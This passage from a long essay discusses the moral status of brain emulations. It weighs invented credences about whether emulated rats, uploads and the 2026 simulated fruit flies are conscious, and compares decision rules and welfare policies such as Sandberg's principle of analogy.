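| Level 5, ordinary computer | 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Level 6, ordinary computer | 0.60 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Level 4, suitable hardware | 0.60 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Level 6, suitable hardware | 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.40 | 2.5 |

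The order of the levels can't change, because finer levels satisfy everything that coarser ones do. The advice that a laboratory use the coarsest model that answers its question therefore holds for any choice of credences. The value of hardware relative to detail does change. For the sceptic, level 4 on suitable hardware is better than level 6 on an ordinary computer. The sceptic also has much less reason to upload, since no design scores above 0.40 and the remaining 0.60 is out of reach of any emulation, however detailed.

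The two purposes call for opposite cautious assumptions, so each party can test its plan against the credences that make it look worse. The laboratory should check that its plan is still acceptable if the level 4 model has a 0.45 chance of being conscious, and the person planning an upload should check that theirs is still worthwhile if the chance is 0.15. A plan that passes only on the more favorable credences depends on a guess that nobody can defend well.

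### Rules for turning the numbers into a decision

The simplest rule is to pick the theory one finds most plausible and act as if it were true. The builder then gets definite instructions and doesn't have to average views that may have little in common. But in the first set of credences, the theories on which level 4 is enough and the theories on which no emulation is conscious are tied for the largest share, at 0.25 each. A shift of 0.01 would decide whether the builder treats the rat as certainly conscious or certainly not. The result also depends on how one groups the theories, since splitting the leading group in two can put another group first. A sceptic who follows the rule ignores a 0.15 chance that a level 4 rat feels its seizures. Builders of emulations have less reason than usual to accept these drawbacks, because a fine emulation can satisfy many theories at once.

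Maximising expected value uses all the credences. One multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose a useful answer about seizures is worth as much as sparing eight rats the experiment, and the chance of getting one is 0.50 at level 3, 0.90 at level 4, and 0.95 at levels 5 and 6. With ten runs, level 4 has an expected value of 0.90 × 8 − 10 × 0.45 = 2.7.

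| Level, on an ordinary computer | 10 runs | 20 runs | 10 runs, sceptic's credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.7 | −1.8 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 2.1 | −3.4 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 1.6 | −4.4 | 5.1 |

Level 4 is best for ten runs on either set of credences. From 13 runs onwards, level 3 is better than level 4 on the first set, despite its poor chance of answering the question. By 20 runs, even level 3 is no better than cancelling the study. So the right level depends on how many times the laboratory plans to run the model, which a rule based only on theories would leave out.

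For an upload whose life would be worth twice the present one, the expected value is 0.90 at level 4, 1.10 at level 5 and 1.20 at level 6, compared with 1 for staying alive. This person should therefore refuse level 4 and accept level 5. With the sceptic's credences, even the best design gives 0.80, so the sceptic should refuse them all. These margins are small compared with the uncertainty in the credences. The method also needs a common scale for a rat's pain and a scientific result, and nobody has one. It is most useful for seeing which assumption a decision depends on.

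The third approach is to set a risk threshold and take precautions above it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) describes how this works for AI systems. Developers need do nothing unless the risk exceeds the threshold, at which point they owe the system proportionate measures to limit its suffering. These measures should be relatively cheap, so that not too much is wasted if the system turns out to feel nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Birch declines to put a number on the threshold and asks whether it would be irresponsible to ignore the chance of sentience.

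McClelland objects that estimates of AI consciousness have such wide margins of error that nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold a system falls on. The two sets of credences illustrate the problem. With a threshold of 0.30, a level 4 rat needs precautions on the first set, where its probability is 0.45, but not on the second, where it is 0.15. But the objection applies only when the plausible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Every emulation in the table exceeds a threshold of 0.01, even on the sceptic's credences, and Bradley and Saad argue for a standard at least that strict. However, such a low threshold can't help anyone choose between level 3 and level 6, since both exceed it.

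A threshold also doesn't account for the number of runs. With a threshold of 0.30, a laboratory could run a model a million times without precautions if its chance of suffering were 0.29, but would need precautions for a single run at 0.31. It makes sense to use a low threshold to decide whether a project owes its emulation any care, and expected value to choose the level and the number of runs.

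Some philosophers would avoid the problem by not creating such systems. McClelland cites Metzinger's proposal for a moratorium on AI that might be conscious, and a similar argument by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza against making systems whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland replies that people also disagree about which systems' consciousness is uncertain, as they do about today's language models. That reply is weaker for emulations of mammals, since hardly anyone who is unsure which theory is right could be certain whether a working level 4 rat emulation is conscious. The stronger objection is that the rule would also forbid uploading a dying patient who understood the risk and wanted to take it, and would make the seizure laboratory go back to using live rats.

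McClelland's own remedy is to ask whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, a question ordinary science can investigate. Similarly, one can rule out colour experience in sharks, which see in one colour channel, without knowing whether they are conscious. For a model of a rat's visual cortex, the answer may well be no, and the laboratory could then run it at any level with little worry. For a whole rat brain, the answer is almost certainly yes, because a good emulation reproduces the rat's pain circuits. The remedy helps a laboratory decide which parts of the brain to include, but doesn't reduce the risk from emulating the whole brain.

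### When a tiny credence takes over

Expected value can let an almost certainly false theory decide the choice, which is a well-known weakness. Suppose we move 0.001 of credence from the last group to a theory on which only a level 10 emulation, which tracks every molecule, would be conscious, but its experience would be a million times as valuable as an ordinary person's. The candidate's life at level 6 had an expected value of 1.2, while this theory alone contributes 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to level 10. Even if there were only a one in a hundred chance that anyone would ever build the necessary computer, the contribution would be 10. The candidate should apparently turn down level 6 and put everything into a machine with 10¹⁸ times as much computing power.

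The theory with a tiny credence determines the choice because more is at stake if it is true than if the other theories are. A very long uploaded life would not change the choice between levels in this way, because it would multiply the value of every successful upload equally, but it would affect the choice between uploading and staying alive. A one in a thousand chance of a million happy years has an expected value of 1,000 happy years, so a healthy person would have to give up a normal life for it.

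One reply is that the 0.001 was never a serious estimate. A commenter on *Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)*, a 2026 post by Shiller, Clatterbuck and colleagues, illustrates the problem with gravity, which weakens with the square of distance, an exponent of −2. If 60 per cent of a group of seven-year-olds chose −2, 20 per cent −20 and 20 per cent −200, the weighted average would be −45.2. Cutting each wrong answer's weight to one-thirtieth, a tenth of an equal share, still gives about −9.2, which a great deal of evidence rules out. The commenter argues that people who guess weights rarely make them small enough for the extreme answers. In reply, Shiller defended weights that reflect disagreement among experts, because the aim was a result that people with different views could accept.

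The reply works well against the level 10 theory. Someone who writes down 0.001 usually means "very unlikely", and has not considered whether the figure should be a thousand times smaller. The claim that experience becomes a million times more valuable when a program tracks molecules needs its own support, and without that support its credence should be much lower. But nobody can say whether it should be one in a million, which would still let the theory noticeably affect the result, or one in a trillion, which would not. The calculation therefore depends on a number that no evidence constrains, which is a good reason to rely on it only a little.

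There may also be equally unlikely theories that imply the opposite. Perhaps a level 10 emulation would suffer a million times as intensely, because it would feel every chemical imbalance in a body it doesn't have. If we also give that theory a credence of 0.001, the two cancel. But the right credences may not be exactly equal, and with stakes this large a tiny difference would determine which level to choose.

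A candidate could also put an upper limit on how much any outcome counts. Agar's point that people value a second fortune less than the first suggests a limit for one's own life. If no uploaded life can count for more than ten ordinary ones, the level 10 theory contributes at most 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, and the candidate can ignore it. A limit is harder to defend for the suffering of other people or animals, because the billionth rat in pain suffers as much as the first.

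The bluntest solution is to ignore any theory with a credence below some cut-off, such as 0.001. As with following one's favourite theory, the result depends on how the theories are grouped. The 0.05 for theories that need level 6 could be split among a hundred variants, each with its own list of essential chemicals and a credence of 0.0005. A cut-off applied to each variant would discard them all. Builders who use a cut-off should therefore apply it to the combined credence of theories that share a requirement, such as level 6 chemistry, and not to each theory separately.

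None of these replies justifies a laboratory in dismissing ordinary small risks. A 1 per cent chance that a worker like Emma is conscious is ten times the 0.001 in the example, rests on arguments that many experts accept, and concerns a familiar kind of suffering. A person planning an upload should also consider unlikely theories when they are easy to satisfy. Someone with a credence of 0.001 that single molecules matter need not wait for a level 10 computer, but may have reason enough to choose a preservative that keeps the molecules in place.

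## Treat the running emulation as possibly conscious

Suppose the laboratory that studies seizures has chosen level 4 and is now running its emulated rat. On the first set of invented credences, there is a 0.45 chance that the rat is conscious, and the staff cannot find out by experiment whether it is. They still have to decide whether to give it a painkiller, whether they may switch it off at night, and what to do with the copies.

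### Sandberg's rule

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals. A laboratory should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the animal it copies, and should treat the emulation as it would have to treat that animal. Sandberg applies the principle only "absent countervailing evidence" (quoted in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*), so a laboratory need not follow it if it shows that the model differs from the animal in some way that matters.

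Sandberg's main reason for treating a running emulation as possibly conscious is that nobody can settle the question first. In an interview with Live Science, Sandberg expected no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it. A laboratory that waits for proof will in practice treat the emulation as an object, perhaps permanently. The fact that nobody has seen software suffer offers little reassurance. Sandberg told Ars Technica that all our experience of suffering comes from flesh and blood, and that software might suffer in its own way, or even in a worse one.

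Another reason, according to Sandberg, is that someone who pinches the tail of an emulated mouse acts on the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real one. Laboratories also have an incentive to call their models mere simulations, because that saves them work and arguments. Once people have decided that something doesn't matter morally, they have a motive to keep believing it. Sandberg would like modellers to keep the question open even if they are fairly sure of the answer.

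The rule covers all mental properties, not only consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that some of their fellow philosophers think consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral status, and that the debate is far from settled. Sandberg is also undecided. A rat may matter partly because it has goals of its own, and an accurate emulation has something like those goals, since it seeks food and avoids shocks. Even someone sure that software feels nothing could then have a reason to treat the emulation with some care.

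Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza provide some support for the rule in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They argue that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. A laboratory that protects its live rats but not its emulated one therefore has to name the difference. It could name the computer's physical structure or its lack of a metabolism, for example, but it can rely on these only as far as it believes the theories behind them. On the credences above, the chance that some such difference exists is 0.55, which is too low to justify ignoring what may be a rat in pain.

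### What the rule asks of a laboratory

In many countries, researchers who want to experiment on rats need approval from an ethics committee. The committee asks whether they could do without the animals, use fewer of them, or hurt them less. All three questions also apply to an emulated rat. The laboratory could emulate only a slice of cortex instead of the whole rat, or hurt the rat less by ending each run as soon as the seizure is recorded.

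For emulations, using fewer rats means doing fewer runs, and software has an advantage over live animals. If the program stores its random numbers, a second run from the same saved state with the same inputs will produce exactly the same spikes. Researchers can learn nothing from the second run that they couldn't learn from a recording of the first. A laboratory that records everything once and shares the recording needs some disk space, but it can spare the emulated rat many seizures.

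The law is a poor guide to what counts as equal treatment. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, so a laboratory that gave an emulated rat only the protection the act requires for a real one could give it no protection at all. Chomanski adds that some scholars think officials enforce the act too weakly even for the animals it covers, and that there is little solid evidence on how well ethics committees protect human research participants. So it makes more sense to copy what good laboratories do for their animals than to do only what the law requires.

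#### Pain

Sandberg told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers could work far better than real ones, because a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. In a level 4 rat with a simulated body, this could be as easy as setting the input from the body's pain receptors to zero.

That would not be enough for the seizure study. Ars Technica notes that the proposal assumes pain is the only way an animal can suffer. A rat can also be frightened or exhausted, and the seizure itself might cause some of this, since it starts in the brain and needs no input from the body. The laboratory would have to find the circuits for distress and silence them without changing the seizure, then compare runs with and without the change to see whether it had succeeded. Boredom is another risk, because the emulation might lack the cage, bedding and other rats that a live rat has. According to io9's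 *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg suggested that virtual environments might be too dull and need improving.

#### Pausing, copying and deletion

Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly stops a being's experience and identity. A pause with a saved state doesn't cause suffering or end the rat's experience permanently, so switching the rat off overnight is more like dreamless sleep than death, unless consciousness depends on physical timing in a way that a pause would disturb.

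Deleting the only copy is closer to killing, but laboratories kill most of their rats at the end of an experiment, so a rule of equal treatment allows it. Destroying an emulation and restoring it from a backup falls between the two. Sandberg calls this a partial death, in which the emulation loses only its memories since the backup.

*Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's announcement of Sandberg's paper, lists as an open question what happens if someone kills one version of an emulation and leaves others running. The answer matters less for a rat than for a person, since most of what can go wrong for a rat happens while it is running. Restoring the rat to its state before a seizure keeps it from learning to dread the next one, but doesn't undo the seizure or any pain it caused. A laboratory that does this after each of a thousand seizures has still put a rat through all of them.

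These problems are harder with human emulations. Early scans may be flawed and produce brain-damaged people. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's argument that if we may not end the life of a person in some condition, we may not end an emulation in the same condition. Laboratories might then have to look after many emulated patients with no realistic hope of a cure. It isn't clear whether they could store these patients until someone found a treatment.

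A human emulation might also volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment on the understanding that it will be restored from a backup afterwards. Current ethics forbids researchers to do some things even to themselves, although Sandberg notes that views on acceptable risk have changed over time. The copy that suffers remembers agreeing, but it may change its mind halfway through. Unlike a volunteer in an ordinary experiment, it can then leave only if someone has given it a way to stop the program.

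To protect emulated people from whoever runs the computer, Sandberg suggests strict privacy, encryption, tamper-resistant machines, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware, which is in a sense their body. Chomanski's doubts about regulators apply to these protections too.

### Three other policies for the same rat

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch argues that people should take precautions to protect any "sentience candidate", in proportion to the risk. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence makes feeling a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to work out what might harm the system and how to prevent it. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to judge which precautions are proportionate.

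In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030*, Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people should give at least some moral consideration to any being with at least a one in a thousand chance of being conscious. The consideration need not be much. One way to decide how much is to multiply the harm a being would suffer if it were conscious by the chance that it is.

Schwitzgebel and Garza give advice for an earlier stage: avoid creating systems whose moral status is unclear. They say builders should make machines that clearly deserve no special consideration, or machines that clearly deserve it and then receive it. They are mainly concerned with AI that might deserve the consideration we give to humans, so applying their advice to a rat emulation extends it somewhat.

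The table applies the four policies to the level 4 rat and to a level 2 model in which each region of the rat's brain is a single unit. One unit can hardly represent a particular sight or pain, so suppose the level 2 model has a 0.005 chance of being conscious.

| Policy | Level 4 rat, chance 0.45 | Level 2 rat, chance 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Treat each run as an experiment on a live rat | Probably no duties, because its activity is too unlike a rat's |
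| Birch | Take the precautions that a citizens' panel finds proportionate | Probably no duties yet, because nobody could say what would harm it |
| Sebo and Long | Give its interests weight, and run it if the benefits are large enough | Give its interests a little weight |
| Schwitzgebel | Don't build it | Build it |

The policies conflict most sharply when the laboratory can replace live animals with emulations. Suppose two runs of the level 4 model would give the same information as one experiment on a live rat. Sandberg's rule, taken literally, counts the runs as two rats, so the laboratory should use the live one. If the laboratory weights harm by probability, as Sebo and Long's policy allows, the two runs count as 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 of a rat, and it should use the model. Schwitzgebel's advice rules out the model altogether, so the laboratory must use the live rat or give up the study. Birch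 would leave the choice to the panel.

Sandberg's rule implies that a laboratory should hurt a live animal that almost certainly feels pain to spare two emulated ones that may not. That seems wrong, and it follows from treating the possibility that emulations feel pain as a certainty. This does little harm when a laboratory is deciding how to look after an emulation, but it distorts any comparison with a live animal. The laboratory can therefore use Sandberg's rule for daily care, and use probabilities to choose between an emulated rat and a live one. Both methods would often lead to the same choice, because the emulated rat can have a perfect painkiller and the live one can't.

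Schwitzgebel's advice is weak for a different reason: it comes too late once the emulated rat is running. But Schwitzgebel and Garza also discuss simulated beings that already exist, and in a passage Chomanski quotes, they write that whoever manages a simulated world has "the obligations of a god", because that person can change anything in it, including its inhabitants' minds. On this view, the laboratory owes the emulated rat much more than it would owe a caged one.

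### How coarse a model can be before the rule lapses

The hardest objection to Sandberg's rule is that it has no obvious lower limit. Anyone can write a crude program and call it a rat emulation. If that program doesn't deserve to be treated like a rat, the rule must start to apply somewhere between it and a perfect emulation.

Sandberg's own example of countervailing evidence suggests a limit to the rule. He told Ars Technica that if the electrical activity inside the model didn't look like the activity in a real animal, the simulation would not be close at all. Researchers can run this test, but the result depends on the level of detail they compare. A level 3 model has no spikes, so it fails a comparison of spikes, yet it might match the average activity of every group of neurons in the rat's brain. Whether the rule still applies to that model depends on whether consciousness needs spikes,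 which nobody knows.

A model that matches the animal's brain poorly may also still feel something. Sandberg's second example is a model whose activity looks like an epileptic seizure. It is probably not conscious, since people usually lose consciousness in a major seizure, but Sandberg finds it more worrying because it is closer to a working brain. In a warning quoted by io9, Thomas Metzinger compares the first conscious machines to infants that researchers have deliberately created with mental disabilities. He warns that such machines would have all kinds of defects and would experience them. A slightly wrong model might therefore be worse off than the animal it copies. If bad emulations were exempt from the rule, laboratories would have an incentive to build the kind most likely to go wrong.

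Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild, a simulated infant from the early 2000s, is a hard case. Each region of its brain had only 21 neurons, but the many regions formed a fairly complex network. It also had a simple body whose blood sugar fell as it used energy and rose when it drank milk. It died if its blood sugar reached zero, and it could cry for help from a human operator. Sandberg worries about CyberChild and considers it in a sense more meaningful as an organism than Spaun, a brain model with 2.5 million neurons that solves problems but has almost no body.

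The roadmap's levels don't help here, because they describe how finely a model represents the brain's parts, not how many of those parts it includes. Size doesn't settle the matter either. Eugene Izhikevich once simulated 100 billion neurons, more than a human brain has, but he connected them at random, and few people would worry about that network more than about a mouse.

Sandberg's rule doesn't cover CyberChild, because CyberChild is a simulation rather than an emulation. Cotterill didn't copy any baby's brain, so there is no original whose mental properties we could assume CyberChild shares. Applied literally, without this distinction, the rule would absurdly give CyberChild the protection of a human baby.

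But CyberChild might be conscious even if the rule doesn't cover it. Read literally, global workspace theory implies that a very small program with the right organisation would be conscious. Twenty-one neurons that are each either on or off can form about two million (2²¹) patterns, so even one region of CyberChild could in principle distinguish a great many situations. Most people will still think CyberChild is very unlikely to be conscious, and Bostrom and Shulman's view that significant consciousness needs significant complexity supports them. But that conclusion has to come from judging the theories, not from the rule.

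One workable limit would be to apply the rule in full only to emulations that respond as the animal does when researchers disturb them. For an emulation that fails this test, the laboratory would scale its duties to the chance that the emulation is conscious, so they would shrink as that chance falls but would not disappear at any particular level. At level 3, where the chance is 0.20, five runs count as one rat. At level 2, where it is 0.005, one rat takes 200 runs, so a laboratory that runs the model ten times can ignore the risk. A laboratory that runs it a million times has, in expectation, done the equivalent of 5,000 experiments on live rats, which is enough to justify looking for a simple precaution.

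### The simulated flies of 2026

These questions were mostly hypothetical until March 2026, when the company Eon Systems published a video of a fruit fly in a virtual world. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company claims to have connected a complete emulation of the brain to a simulated body.

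Eon Systems' own description, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain is the spiking model by Shiu and colleagues, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The body has 87 joints and obeys simulated physics. The software passes signals between the two every 15 milliseconds. When virtual dust lands on the fly, for example, the software activates touch neurons in the antennae, and their activity spreads through the mapped wiring to neurons that make the body groom itself.

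Much of what looks lifelike in the video comes from separate software that moves the legs and was trained to imitate the way real flies walk. The brain model only steers, through a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. The model also receives signals from a simulated visual system, but Eon's team calls them somewhat "decorative" because they hardly affect what the fly does. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

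A more complete map followed in September. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), gives the total as 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map so far. *Nature* published another map of a whole fly nervous system in June, which The Transmitter describes in *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*. The nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, carries the signals that move the legs, so including it lets a simulated brain, in principle, control a simulated body through the fly's own wiring.

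Anyone could download the September map, and within days people were using it in games. According to Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), the first demonstration to spread widely came on 5 September, when Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a fly in Minecraft whose simulated neurons influenced whether it flew, groomed or looked for food. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported versions that played Doom and Super Mario 64 by the following Monday. Others had the fly trade cryptocurrency or live on a computer's desktop.

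#### Why Mineault says the flies are not conscious

Mineault went through the demonstrations whose code was available and concluded that the virtual brains weren't conscious and that nobody was torturing them. Most of the demonstrations don't run a full loop from sensing to movement. The fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber was trained so heavily on one song that it can't play others, and it makes little use of what it sees. In other projects, programmers trained flexible software on top of the fly's wiring, and that software produces the behavior.

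Mineault also explains that the wiring diagram gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes, or how the neurons' own electrical properties differ.

These are good reasons to deny that the games show a fly's mind at work, but weaker reasons to deny that the network has any experience. Even if separate software plays the game, the simulated neurons still fire, and complete locked-in syndrome suggests that neural activity may not need to control anything to be conscious. The missing loop would be decisive only on theories that tie experience to acting in a world.

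Amateurs can also give an emulation a body and feed the results of its movements back to it, at least roughly. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a home computer that simulates all of a fly's roughly 166,700 neurons, running about one and a half times faster than real time with a gaming graphics card. A webcam serves as the eyes, and the motor neurons drive a small walking machine whose motion sensors send signals back to the fly's sense of balance. The builder notes that the Doom and Mario versions have no such feedback. But the connections between the simulated brain and the machine are artificial. Software works out the movement in the camera image and passes it straight to neurons deep in the visual system, and it reduces the activity of whole groups of leg neurons to a single speed for each side of the machine.

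So the missing biology is Mineault's stronger point. But Mineault also explains that wiring varies little from fly to fly and does much of what learning does in a mammal's cortex, so a model built from wiring alone captures more of a fly than it would of a mouse.

### The chance that a simulated fly is conscious

The method from the rat example can also put numbers on this dispute, though they are again invented. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a living fruit fly is conscious, and a 0.45 chance that level 4 preserves whatever makes it conscious. A faithful level 4 emulation of a fly then has a 0.3 × 0.45 ≈ 0.14 chance of being conscious.

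None of the 2026 fly emulations is faithful. If there is a 0.2 chance that an emulation without learning, internal states or measured synapses still has what matters for consciousness, Eon's fly would have a 0.135 × 0.2 = 0.027 chance of being conscious. Another factor of 0.5 seems fair for the games that also lack a full loop, since only some theories require one.

| System | Chance that it is conscious |
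|---|---|
| Living fruit fly | 0.30 |
| Faithful emulation at level 4 | 0.14 |
| Eon's fly in its simulated body | 0.027 |
| Game without a full loop | 0.014 |

The first multiplication probably gives too high a result, because it assumes that the two chances are independent. The theories that make a living fly a good candidate for consciousness are often those that no software could satisfy. Chandaria and colleagues' illustrative fly had all the marks of a living body but only four of the seven computational indicators. Suppose a fly has only a 0.2 chance of being conscious if one of the theories that level 4 satisfies is true, and a 0.38 chance on the other theories. The living fly's chance is still 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.38 = 0.30. But the faithful emulation's chance is only the first term, 0.09, and the chances for the other two simulated flies fall by a third as well.

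Even then, all of them remain above Sebo and Long's threshold of one in a thousand. Starting from the original 0.135, the games fall below that threshold only if one thinks the chance that they kept what matters is less than about 1 in 135. Mineault's flat denial implies a chance at least that low. The denial may be right, but the evidence about missing loops and missing synapse data can't support so strong a claim.

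The question of what the fly could feel has a more reassuring answer. In a forum post about Eon's fly, Braathen asked whether people could improve the world by running millions of simulated flies in ideal conditions. Someone who replied leaned towards yes, but became much less confident after reading Eon's own account, because the model didn't seem to be a full copy of a fly's brain. A million of Eon's flies would count as 27,000 conscious ones in expectation, but the limits the company lists make it hard to say what ideal conditions would do for them, since a fly that is never hungry gets no satisfaction from being full.

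### How to treat a simulated fly

Even if Sandberg's rule applies here, it requires little, because laboratories face hardly any restrictions on what they do to insects. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, points out that researchers have bred and killed many millions of fruit flies, and thinks it would be absurd to stop the games. Webb also thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to feel anything, but the demonstrations still left Webb with a nagging sense that something was wrong.

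Webb traces this to a lack of respect. The wiring came from an animal that was once alive, and if people treat it as a toy, they may do the same with wiring from a cat or a human baby. Webb also sees a small chance that the fly's wiring will be an ancestor of software that can feel. Webb proposes starting to practise gratitude towards such models in small ways, while the stakes are low.

An advantage of the argument from habit is that it doesn't depend on the fly being conscious. Kant similarly argued that kicking a dog is wrong because it is cruel, although he thought animals didn't matter in themselves. But the argument may also condemn harmless behavior, since millions of people shoot monsters in Doom without becoming cruel, so far as anyone can tell. Webb could answer that the monsters were never alive, but nobody has studied, for simulated flies, whether this difference changes how players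 treat animals.

The case for caution is stronger if a game lets players hurt the fly. A programmer can represent an injury by drawing it on the screen, which affects no simulated neuron, or by activating the simulated versions of neurons that respond to damage in a living fly. Only the second might cause pain, and a popular game might do it millions of times. If the emulation has a 0.014 chance of being conscious, a million such injuries would amount to 14,000 injuries to conscious flies in expectation. Players can't see the difference, so a developer loses nothing by only drawing the injury.
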